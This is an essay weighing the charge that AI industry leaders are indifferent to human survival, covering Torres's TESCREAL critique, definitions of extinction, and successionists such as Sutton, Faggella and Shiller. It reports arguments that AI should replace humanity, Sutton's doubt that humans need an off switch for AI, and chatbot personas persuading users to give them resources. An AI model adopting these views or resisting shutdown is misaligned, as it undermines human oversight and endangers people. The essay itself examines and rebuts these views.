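# Do tech leaders care whether humanity survives? The accusation of indifference and the evidence about AI developers' motives

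## The accusation and the terms it depends on

Several companies, most of them American, are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Some of the people who run, finance and staff these companies have said publicly that such AI could kill everyone, yet the work continues. Critics of the industry explain this by saying that these people care little or not at all whether humanity survives, and that anyone who reads their essays and interviews closely can see it.

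The best-known of these critics is Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction. Torres's *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, in the magazine *Jacobin*, opens with the claim that it is "not just a figure of speech" to call tech titans indifferent to humanity. It names Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, and attributes to many of their peers a worldview in which replacing humans with digital beings counts as progress. The title of the essayist Rebecca Solnit's *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026) makes a stronger charge, but much of the essay describes present harms: gas-fired data centres, an insurer that plaintiffs accuse of letting a faulty model overrule doctors, and chatbots implicated in suicides. These harms bear on what companies will tolerate, but are weak evidence that anyone wants people dead. Liz Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley's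 Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, focuses instead on belief, arguing that tech leaders' "eschatology", their picture of where history is heading, shapes how they develop AI behind closed doors.

"Tech leaders" loosely describes people with unequal powers. A founder or chief executive, such as Sam Altman at OpenAI or Dario Amodei at Anthropic, can hold back a model or fund more safety work, within limits that boards and competitors set. An investor like Thiel influences where money goes but seldom a laboratory's daily decisions. Prominent researchers can argue, publish or leave, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. Their views differ as much as their powers do, so a statement by one is not evidence about another unless someone shows a link.

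The idea that machines should succeed us is older than today's AI companies. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw a "postbiological world" in which humanity's artificial offspring had displaced it. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) recounts that Moravec was cheerful about this prospect and suggested ways to help bring it about. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the opposite worry, that a superintelligent machine might kill its makers. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller argued for replacing our species with artificial creatures that would have better lives, and Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* described Google's co-founder Larry Page as a believer in digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many others signed a one-sentence statement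 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Torres replied within two weeks that some signatories meant something unusual by "extinction". That same year Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they hold responsible for this outlook. Coxon's resignation post of September 2026, which accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", drew over 110 million views, according to Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Two months later the heads of rival companies quarrelled in public over whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will.

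### Five claims that people run together

"They don't care about us" can stand for at least five different claims about a given leader. An imaginary speaker goes with each.

- (a) The leader wants AI to replace humanity. "The machines will be better than we are, and I am working to bring the day closer."
- (b) The leader is indifferent to humanity. "I choose my projects for other reasons, and whether people come through doesn't enter into it."
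- (c) The leader cares, and accepts a grave risk for the sake of something else. "I'd be heartbroken if this killed us, and it could, but a cure for every disease is worth the gamble."
- (d) The leader thinks replacement inevitable and does not welcome it. "Machines will take our place whatever anyone does, and I wish they wouldn't."
- (e) The leader cares and is mistaken about what is safe. "I would never release anything that could kill people, and our tests show that this can't."

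Someone who longs for artificial successors is not indifferent to humanity's future. Moravec had thought hard about that future and had a preference about it. An indifferent executive needs no philosophy, and so may never reveal that indifference in essays or interviews. Critics who work from texts can therefore find people who favor replacement more easily than people who don't care.

In a short quotation, someone who predicts with regret that AI will replace humans can sound just like someone who welcomes it. Musk has held for over a decade that humans will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, and Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that he recently repeated this view. Taken alone, the remark could express contempt or alarm, and it doesn't quite predict extinction, since pets are alive. But Musk has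 also backed technology for joining brains to computers so that humans keep an advantage. Even though he owns a company that makes it, his support for this technology fits badly with welcoming the outcome he describes.

The gamble and the honest mistake are hard to separate. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), publicly agreed with him: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he personally puts the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and that he thinks the company is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more worried. If they are sincere, they don't think the technology is harmless, but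 they could still be mistaken about whether their company's participation reduces the danger. Claim (e) therefore covers two possible errors, one about the danger and one about one's own effect on it, and an admission of fear rules out only the first.

Some of the industry's harshest opponents lean towards error as the explanation for the laboratories' behaviour. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that a fatalistic wish to be there when it happens plays a part, but attributes most of the behaviour to the more ordinary kind of mistake by which inventors have often killed themselves. Its example is Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when an engine he was testing exploded.

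### What would have to survive

A posthuman is a being descended from humans or made by them but radically different from them, such as an uploaded mind (a person's mind copied into a computer) or an autonomous AI. Some writers define the term more narrowly. *Against the Empire* (2008), an article on how advanced civilisations might develop, uses it for possible descendants of ours whose basic capacities exceed ours so far that we could no longer clearly call them human. The article uses the term neutrally, without praise or blame.

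The word "extinction" is ambiguous if posthumans could succeed us. Torres uses *terminal extinction* for the end of our species, *Homo sapiens*, whether or not anything succeeds it, and *final extinction* for the end of our species with no successors. In the stock example from this literature, an AI with a badly chosen goal kills everyone and makes paperclips forever. The AI is itself a successor, so the extinction is terminal but not final. Torres uses *normative extinction* for cases like this, where successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

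| What happens | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Do people now alive die early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war kills 99% of humanity | No | No | Yes, most of them |
| An engineered virus kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone freely stops having children | Yes | Yes, if no successors exist | No |
| Posthumans arise, and the last humans die of old age | Yes | No | No |
| An AI kills everyone and carries on | Yes | No | Yes |

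A leader who says "I oppose human extinction" has therefore not said which rows of the table he objects to. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls the sentence meaningless without further detail, because many futurists count our successors as human. "Meaningless" is a little strong, since anyone who says the sentence presumably objects to the virus. The ambiguity is also not always an evasion, since AI safety researchers have raised it themselves. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) asks whether humanity would be extinct if only software emulations of people remained, and lists the question among the debates it leaves aside.

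*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of extinction if some people lived through it. Humanity could therefore survive in the strict biological sense even if most people now alive were killed. Philosophers differ widely on how much weight to give the survival of the species and the survival of living people. In 1984 Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everybody also prevents all future generations from existing. Someone who agrees with him may care passionately about the species but consider the eight billion people now living a small part of what is at stake. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because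 of the suffering and early death it involves could be devoted to every living person, yet not be distressed if the species dwindled because people stopped having children.

Wellbeing is a third matter. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that talk of apocalypse encourages the public to overlook data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Her complaint could be entirely right about a leader who sincerely fears extinction. Similarly, a company's poor treatment of its users does not show that its chief executive is content for the species to end.

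### Motive, side effect and recklessness

A motive is the goal for which a person acts. A belief is something the person thinks is true, and a prediction is a belief about the future. Torres makes the accusation forcefully but keeps these apart, distinguishing in *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, written for Truthdig, between descriptive claims about how things are and normative claims about how they ought to be. "AI will replace us" is a descriptive claim, but Page made a normative one by using the word "desirable".

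A foreseen side effect is a result that a person expects from an act but does not act to bring about. Someone who drives to work knows that the trip wears down the tyres, but does not drive for that purpose. The distinction between intended and foreseen effects goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, he held that a person may intend only one of an act's two effects, and so may kill an attacker while intending only to stay alive. Likewise, an executive who expects AI to put millions out of work may be aiming at something else, though that alone does not excuse him.

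One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine offering a leader the same technology, at the same speed and profit, with a guarantee that humanity will survive and not be replaced. A leader who wants humanity replaced would refuse. An indifferent leader would have no reason to accept or refuse. A leader who has been gambling with humanity's survival would accept at once, with relief. The test is hard to run in practice because real safety measures cost money or give competitors time to get ahead.

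Indifference here means giving no weight, or almost none, in one's decisions to whether people survive or fare well. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm, and a person can do that while caring a good deal about the harm, as drunk drivers do with their children in the back seat. This definition follows the law fairly closely. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and acts knowingly when aware that the harm is practically certain. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's reporter to explain that taking even a substantial risk need not be reckless if it serves a proper purpose, as it does in surgery. AI leaders who speak of curing diseases are in effect claiming the surgeon's position, although a surgeon's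 patient has usually agreed to the operation.

For a court, then, it may matter less than it does to critics whether a leader didn't care about a risk or cared but gambled anyway, since either leader can consciously disregard it. What the leader knew matters a great deal, because someone who never saw the danger was not reckless in this sense, though perhaps negligent. Admissions of fear are evidence of that knowledge, so they could hurt a company more than any essay about posthumans.

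The case for binding rules does not depend on developers' motives, because a builder who is wrong about safety can kill as many people as one who doesn't care. But motives might affect which rules regulators should choose. Good evidence of danger should persuade a leader who is honestly mistaken. A leader who takes the risk because rivals would otherwise get there first may welcome a limit that binds everyone. Evidence and appeals would have little effect on an indifferent leader, so regulators would have to rely on penalties. Even penalties may not deter someone who thinks replacing humanity with AI is worth any sacrifice.

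The public mostly has to decide whom to believe. When chief executives said in September 2026 that they were willing to slow down and accept regulation, Solnit observed that many people distrusted the whole industry too much to take its leaders at their word, and that some had suggested Coxon's warning was a publicity stunt.

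## The argument that tech leaders' writings reveal indifference to human survival

Torres thinks a tech leader can sincerely say that humanity must not go extinct, yet use "humanity" to mean something that could continue with no human beings alive. The argument therefore doesn't require the leaders to be lying, which is what people who distrust the AI industry usually suspect.

Torres once held this outlook. After leaving evangelical Christianity, Torres took up transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of body, mind and lifespan through technology, and in the early 2010s wrote about AI alongside some of the movement's best-known names. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Torres now describes themself as an "ardent apostate". Apostates tend to know the literature well and read it with little charity, and Torres's essays show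 signs of both.

The fullest version of the argument appeared in April 2024, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Influential people in Silicon Valley want a future in which posthumans run the world.
2. In that future our own species would die out, or survive only on the margins.
3. These people count posthumans as part of "humanity". They therefore object to final extinction, which leaves no successors, but not to terminal extinction, the end of *Homo sapiens*.
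4. Their concern about "human extinction" therefore does not cover our species.
5. This outlook drives the building of superintelligence.

If step 3 is true of someone, step 4 follows. Step 5 is a claim about causes, and the first four steps don't imply it. A reader could accept all four and still think the companies are motivated by money.

The argument is meant to expose two attitudes, which Torres calls pro-extinctionism and extinction neutralism. Pro-extinctionism is the view that our species should be replaced or cease to exist. Some people who hold it have no interest in technology, such as the few hundred "efilists", who want all life to end because life involves suffering. Extinction neutralism is the milder view that our species' survival matters little once posthumans exist. On that view, according to Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, our species is as disposable as a placenta.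 Torres places nearly everyone in the movements the essay discusses somewhere between the two. Neither attitude is quite the same as indifference to the people now alive.

### Wanting to live for ever

There is good evidence that several leading figures hope for a posthuman future of some kind. In 2018 Altman signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain preserved for later uploading. Musk's Neuralink aims to connect brains to AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is a standard longtermist text, writes that reaching our full potential would probably mean "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today".

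Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, divides such hopes into two kinds. Biological transhumanism, which Thiel favours, would keep the human body but make it immortal and radically different. "Digital eugenics", a phrase Torres borrows from Tegmark, would abandon biology, either by copying human minds into computers or by building separate AIs to take over from us. Torres thinks the digital kind is much more common in Silicon Valley, and calls both kinds pro-extinctionist because they would replace *Homo sapiens*.

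But people who want their brains preserved want to go on existing. A woman can hope to live to 200 without wanting anyone else to die at 80, so the wish for preservation does not show how someone feels about other people's survival.

Torres replies that an upload would not be you. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide, and Torres adds that an uploaded mind, being software, could run as two copies. If each copy were you and one of them died, you would be alive and dead at the same time, which is impossible. Torres concludes that nobody can upload a self, so a world of uploads would not include the people who had hoped to live in it.

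If Torres is right, anyone who uploads is making a fatal mistake, but it doesn't follow that they wanted to die, just as someone who drinks methanol believing it is gin has not chosen poison. The argument from copying also shows only that two copies cannot both be identical to you, which leaves open whether a single upload would be you. In the same book in which he compared the two nuclear wars, Parfit argued that what matters in survival can be present even without strict identity. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, told Religion News Service that Torres is free to believe that an upload with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences would be "not Ozy", but objected to the condescension that comes with it. Part of the disagreement about extinction is therefore about personal identity, since Brennan would count as survival what Torres calls the replacement of people.

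This defence works for people who want to be uploaded or enhanced, but not for those who want separate AIs to take over, since nobody expects to live on as a separate AI. Torres has a much stronger case against this second group and can quote several of them, including Page, Shiller and the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

### Whether posthumans would leave room for us

The transhumanist Ben Goertzel has suggested that "legacy humans" could persist alongside posthumans. Torres accepts that some might, perhaps as pets or like gorillas in a zoo, but doubts that this would last. Keeping us alive would take resources that posthumans might prefer to use for other things, which would give them a reason to get rid of us. The Truthdig essay on the two extinctions therefore calls neutralism "essentially indistinguishable" from pro-extinctionism in practice.

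Many AI safety researchers share the fear behind this forecast. But the forecast is Torres's, so it is evidence of what Goertzel wants only if Goertzel expected the legacy humans to perish and did not mind. The forecast assumes that posthumans would see the Earth mainly as a source of raw materials. Alignment researchers are trying to build systems that care about people, and such a system would have no more reason to clear us away than a rich country has to dig up its national parks. They may fail, but the outcome would then be one they had worked to prevent. Torres has also expressed scepticism about the usual scenarios in which a superintelligence kills everyone, so it is odd that Torres is so sure of this one.

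The forecast has more force against a strict total utilitarian, who thinks the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, summed over everyone who ever lives. In the interview behind the *Jacobin* article, which ZNetwork republished in full, Torres told the journalist Doug Henwood that this theory has significantly influenced the whole outlook and that it treats people as containers for value. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* estimates that computers spread across the reachable universe could run at least 10^58 human lives. The eight billion people alive now are less than one part in 10^48 of that total. A strict believer who had to choose between saving everyone now alive and slightly improving the odds of that future would have to choose the better odds, which would count as indifference to the living because it gives them almost no weight.

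By the same calculation, however, a believer should guard human survival fanatically until posthumans exist, because if we die out first, all 10^58 lives are lost. Bostrom accordingly calls existential catastrophe, a disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, the one kind to avoid "at any cost". The believer would lose interest in us only once our successors could manage alone. Torres's comparison with a placenta fits such a person, but Torres lacks evidence that the chief executives think this way. Musk did call a book by the longtermist William MacAskill a close match for his own philosophy, but longtermists complain that critics attribute the strict theory to all of them when many are unsure of it.

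Torres's complaint is stronger when it rests on consent. In academic work Torres holds, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only for the suffering and early death it involves. On that view there is little to object to if a last generation freely left the Earth to posthumans, so much of Torres's objection to the Silicon Valley version must concern how it would come about. Torres told Henwood that a few very rich men are trying to create a posthuman world without ever having asked the rest of humanity, and "don't really care one bit" what others say. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Torres likewise accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. This charge is serious, and easier to prove than a wish for extinction. But contempt for people's opinions is different from indifference to their survival, since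 a paternalist who ignores what people want may still be anxious to keep them alive.

### What "humanity" covers

The third step of the argument depends on definitions, and Torres can cite real ones. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". In a 2021 paper arguing for longtermism, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" both for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Under Bostrom's definition, an AI could kill every person on Earth and "humanity" would continue. The same is true under Greaves and MacAskill's definition if the AI counts as our descendant and has the required moral status.

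Torres attributes such usage to two "linguistic tricks". One is to stretch "humanity" to include posthumans, and the other is to use "extinction" to mean only final extinction. These amount to the same trick. If "humanity" includes our successors, the end of *Homo sapiens* is not human extinction as long as successors remain, so only final extinction counts. Finding both tricks in an author's work is therefore no more incriminating than finding one.

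"Trick" also implies an intention to mislead, but Greaves and MacAskill state their definition in the paper, which people trying to hide something don't usually do. Torres makes a stronger point about audiences. Most people who hear "we must avoid human extinction" have not read the paper and will assume the speaker wants to protect people like them. That misunderstanding could lead them to support a project they would hate, whether or not anyone planned it.

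However, the definitions come from philosophers, and the accusation is about people who run companies. When Altman said in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", he was surely not picturing a flourishing posthuman world. The one-sentence statement on extinction he signed that year did not define the term, and its signatories included people far outside longtermist circles. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone is worried about the people it would kill, unless there is evidence to the contrary, and a definition in someone else's paper does not provide that evidence.

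Musk is a harder case. In late 2023 he posted that the real battle was between "the extinctionists and the humanists", and Torres thinks he counts himself among the humanists. The Truthdig essay on Team Human counters that Neuralink's goal of merging brains with AI leads to a world dominated by posthumans, and that Musk's only real disagreement with Page is over what should replace us. Torres calls this extinctionism "in an obvious and undeniable sense". It is neither obvious nor undeniable, because a person with a brain implant still belongs to *Homo sapiens* and may have children who do too. Neuralink could be a first step toward a world without humans, but Torres would need to show that Musk wants that outcome.

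### Yudkowsky's trade-off

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the web forum LessWrong and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has probably done more than anyone else to persuade people that superintelligence would kill them. Torres still lists him among the digital eugenicists, with Altman and the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, because of a remark in a podcast interview. Yudkowsky imagined godlike superintelligences that still cared about each other, were aware of the world and were having fun. If "sacrificing" the whole human race were "the only way, and a reliable way" to create them, he said, he "would ultimately make that trade-off."

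He then added that this isn't "the trade-off we are faced with". Torres reported this when quoting him in Truthdig in April 2025, but left it out when using the same quotation in *Digital Eugenics* that July.

The remark commits Yudkowsky to choosing a universe of happy superintelligences without people over a universe of people in which no such superintelligence could ever exist, if he had to pick one. Many readers will find that choice monstrous, and Torres is entitled to hold it against him. But his willingness to make it if forced does not show that he aims to bring about a universe without people, just as a man's willingness to die to save his daughter does not show that he is suicidal.

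Yudkowsky's conditions are evidence against indifference. If he gave human survival no weight, he would have no reason to insist that the sacrifice be the *only* way, since a route that killed everyone would be as good to him as one that spared them. The phrase makes sense only if he would choose a route that spared people whenever one existed. The word "sacrifice" also suggests that he values human survival, because people don't speak of sacrificing what they don't value.

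Yudkowsky's public campaign fits this reading, since someone who wanted AI to replace us would be unlikely to spend years trying to get it banned. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die, and he called for a shutdown. In April 2026 a man who had cited Yudkowsky as an influence was suspected of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Yudkowsky denounced the attack and, Religion News Service reports, insisted that "only law can prevent extinction".

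Torres responds by citing another interview, in which Yudkowsky said that he wasn't concerned about "being replaced by a better organism", but that the organism "won't be better". Torres infers that he would have no problem pressing a button that caused our extinction if a better AI would follow. If Torres is right, Yudkowsky opposes today's AI mainly because it would be a poor successor, rather than because eight billion people would die. He would campaign against today's AI for either reason, so the campaign alone cannot show which one motivates him.

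Yudkowsky has said that a sane planet would shut AI development down and work on making human beings more intelligent. Faggella's interview with him, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, is named after the second proposal. Torres could fairly say that enhanced humans would be on their way to becoming posthuman, and Yudkowsky does want a posthuman future. But enhancement changes living people and keeps them alive. Brennan, who knows him, calls him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". He does seem relaxed about replacement in principle in the second quotation, which is awkward for his defenders, but he does not think that our species should give way to anything a laboratory could now build. The label "pro-extinctionist" describes how he ranks two imaginary futures, but it misrepresents what he is trying to achieve.

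### Seven movements in one bundle

Torres also argues from the groups people associate with. Gebru and Torres described the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies at length in 2024, in the journal *First Monday*. The first, transhumanism, forms the core. Extropians were a 1990s community that discussed AI, mind uploading and life on other planets when few people took these subjects seriously. Singularitarians hope to bring about the "singularity", the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. Cosmists imagine people merging with their technology. Rationalists here are the community that grew up around LessWrong, which tries to correct biases in human thinking and has little to do with Descartes's philosophy. Effective altruists apply similar methods to charity, and their movement gave rise to longtermism, which makes influencing the far future a key moral priority.

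The paper argues that the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work, grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. It says the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It also argues that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. The historical link is real. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. But so were Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, and people who use their methods don't thereby inherit their politics. The claim that the old attitudes persist therefore needs its own evidence. Torres offers some in the Henwood interview, such as fears within the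 movement that less intelligent people will outbreed the rest.

Several critics reject the grouping altogether. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. He said scholars have not engaged seriously with it because its creators habitually use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the idea is still fairly new and increasingly used, that whether it is polemical is a matter of opinion, and that people have good reason to be upset by a movement so dangerous and so often racist.

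James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh make a different complaint. In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, which they discussed in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), they argue that the TESCREAL label joins incompatible philosophies into a single plot by Silicon Valley elites. Both men are left-wing futurists, so their complaint isn't the industry defending itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist. Cosmism is the weakest part of the grouping, but most of the other labels do fit Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and some who dislike the essay's tone have said that noticing such an overlap is hardly a conspiracy theory.

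Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative and objects that it presents very different movements as a monolith. Brennan says that the investor Marc Andreessen, for example, expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it to be able to kill everyone or make them immortal. Torres regards such disputes as family quarrels, vicious because the parties agree on nearly everything else. Many effective altruists think that society isn't ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think that it is, but in Torres's view both want the same civilization spread across many galaxies. Brennan grants some of this, remarking that what Lutherans hate most is a different kind of Lutheran. But the two sides still disagree on the question that matters most for human survival, which is whether to stop AI development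 or speed it up.

Membership in a movement can be a poor guide to what a person believes. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, supports developing AI as fast and with as little regulation as possible. One of its early websites included the line "we have no affinity for biological humans", and its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has agreed that the consciousness he wants to preserve need not be human. But an issue of its newsletter lists human flourishing as a core value and includes the words "we love humans". Torres suspects that the friendlier statements are marketing. That suspicion is reasonable for Verdon, who has said the opposite several times, but much weaker for an investor who added "e/acc" to his profile and may never have read the website.

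Globaia, which has published a simplified guide to the paper's definitions, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people working on AI are unaware of being close to them. On this more careful reading, the paper's claim concerns the ideologies behind the race, not each person in it. That makes the paper easier to defend but weakens the accusation against individuals. If being associated with these ideologies doesn't show what a person believes, it cannot show that Altman or Musk is indifferent to whether people survive.

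### Whether the ideology drives the race

Torres told Henwood that nobody can understand the race to build AGI without these ideologies. Two other critics connect belief and conduct with arguments that hold even if no one favours extinction.

Liz Bucar, a professor of religion, begins her essay for *Time* by observing that everyone has an eschatology, religious or not. In her examples, Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, thinks of a good future as something to build with free childcare and buses, while Stephen Miller, an architect of the US immigration crackdown, thinks of it as something lost that deportations can recover. Bucar argues that what people believe is coming determines what they feel obliged to do now. This seems right, but the same belief about the future can support opposite duties. Yudkowsky and Verdon both expect superintelligence to transform everything, yet Yudkowsky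 feels obliged to prevent it and Verdon to hurry it along.

Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) argues that most of the future tech leaders promise, from mind uploading to empires in space, is fantasy. It begins with Yudkowsky and his hopes of perfect health and immortality. *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026) introduces Yudkowsky as a guru who Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize. Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, says the promised future is convenient for billionaires because it makes present problems look small beside a coming paradise. On his account, tech leaders could neglect people now while believing in a rescue that isn't coming, without wishing anyone dead. Because that belief also serves their financial interests, it is hard to tell whether belief or profit motivates them.

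The best evidence that ideology has mattered comes from the companies' origins. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and called him critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, founded Anthropic with money from backers linked to the same movement. When OpenAI began in 2015, general AI was an unpromising choice for anyone who only wanted to get rich, so belief probably helps explain why people pursued it. Their writings also explain why they chose to build general AI rather than something narrower. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety, and a company without grand ideas about the future might have been content with those.

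That evidence has lost much of its force since general-purpose systems became the product that customers pay for. An investor who had never heard of the singularity would now have good reason to fund the same models. To show that the vision still drives the companies' conduct, Torres would have to find a decision in which OpenAI or Google chose it over profit. John Cadbury, a Quaker, sold drinking chocolate in Birmingham partly to keep people away from alcohol. His firm still sells chocolate, but nobody would explain its conduct today by his views on drink.

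## People who openly favour AI replacing humanity, and how many there are

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Some people defend it publicly. The most eminent is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who pioneered reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. In 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

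### Sutton's children

Sutton compares AIs to children. He asked the writer David A. Price whether a parent would want a button for switching off a child who did the wrong thing, and said people simply assume that they should have one for AI. Price asked whether he would be at peace with it if the AIs decided to wipe humanity out. Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" and that most species die out eventually. If humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", he said, "I think it would be OK". Price's essay appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2025, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces long extracts. Price uses "Cheerful Apocalyptics" for people who think AI may push humanity aside and aren't troubled by it.

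Sutton had given his reasons more fully a month earlier, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks succession is inevitable because no government speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and whatever is most intelligent will in time gain resources and power. He counts "augmented humans" among the possible successors, so people of some kind might still exist. Patel accepted all four steps too readily. States with no common government did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. And the claim about power is true of humans and chimpanzees but much less so among humans, since the most intelligent people are seldom in charge.

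Even if succession is inevitable, it needn't be good. Sutton argues that it is good by asking listeners to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". Plants, animals and people copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Engineers can understand and alter a mind they have designed, and it can go on to design others. Sutton counts this change among the four great stages of cosmic history, and thinks we can choose whether to be proud of these minds as our offspring or horrified by them.

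Patel objected that kinship is a weak reason to hand over power, since Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a coming generation of them. He added that good parents don't plan a child's career but do try to give the child decent values. Sutton wondered whether any values were universal, then agreed that teaching general principles was sensible and said change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That is hard to reconcile with being at peace about AIs that wipe us out, because few people would agree to it.

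The comparison also leaves out most of what makes parenthood safe. Small children are weak, they grow up among adults who can restrain them, and they normally inherit after their parents die of unrelated causes. Parents don't need an off switch because a small child can't seize power. Sutton's question also depends on an AI having the moral standing of a child, which is part of the dispute.

In the Futurism article *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Frank Landymore noted that Sutton was not "calling the shots at big tech firms". That is still true, but Sutton is no longer only an academic. He and a former student have founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

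### Faggella's flame

Daniel Faggella wants a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take our place. The journalist Sigal Samuel heard him make his case at a symposium in New York in September 2025 and describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He likened it to a flame, and humanity to the torch now carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further and experience kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, he suggested, we should let it.

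Even if Faggella is right that spreading consciousness is valuable, that is a poor reason to accept human extinction, because consciousness can spread without humans dying out. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so successors able to spread through space could leave us the whole planet and give up almost nothing.

A harder problem is recognizing a worthy successor. Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness, and a system that learned from human writing could describe bliss fluently whether or not it felt any. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, warns in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* against confusing skill at persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and later systems will be more persuasive. Kulveit also accuses successionists of a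 bait and switch. They defend the mild claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then talk as if that claim covered the forms we are likely to get if nobody intervenes.

Samuel's own reply is that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point, because "it's always value to someone", and we are valuable to ourselves. This works well against Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe, since the universe has no point of view. But a conscious AI would be someone too, and its bliss would be valuable to it. So Samuel has shown that we need not compare our lives with those of AI successors on a single scale and stand aside if ours count for less, but not that the successors' lives would lack value.

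The philosopher Bernard Williams had defended a similar loyalty in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that their part of the universe would be better without us, and thought the only question left for a human being was which side to be on. Successionists call this loyalty speciesism, and Larry Page reportedly said the same of Musk's attachment to humanity. The charge would be fair if loyalty to humans meant that other minds counted for nothing, but it is much weaker against someone who thinks that conscious AIs would matter a great deal and that we still wouldn't be obliged to die for them.

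### Shiller's budget

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) starts from the modest principle that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves. Shiller then supposes that we learn to make artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, and that their lives would be better than ours. Because the planet's resources are finite, whatever goes to humans can't go to these creatures. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

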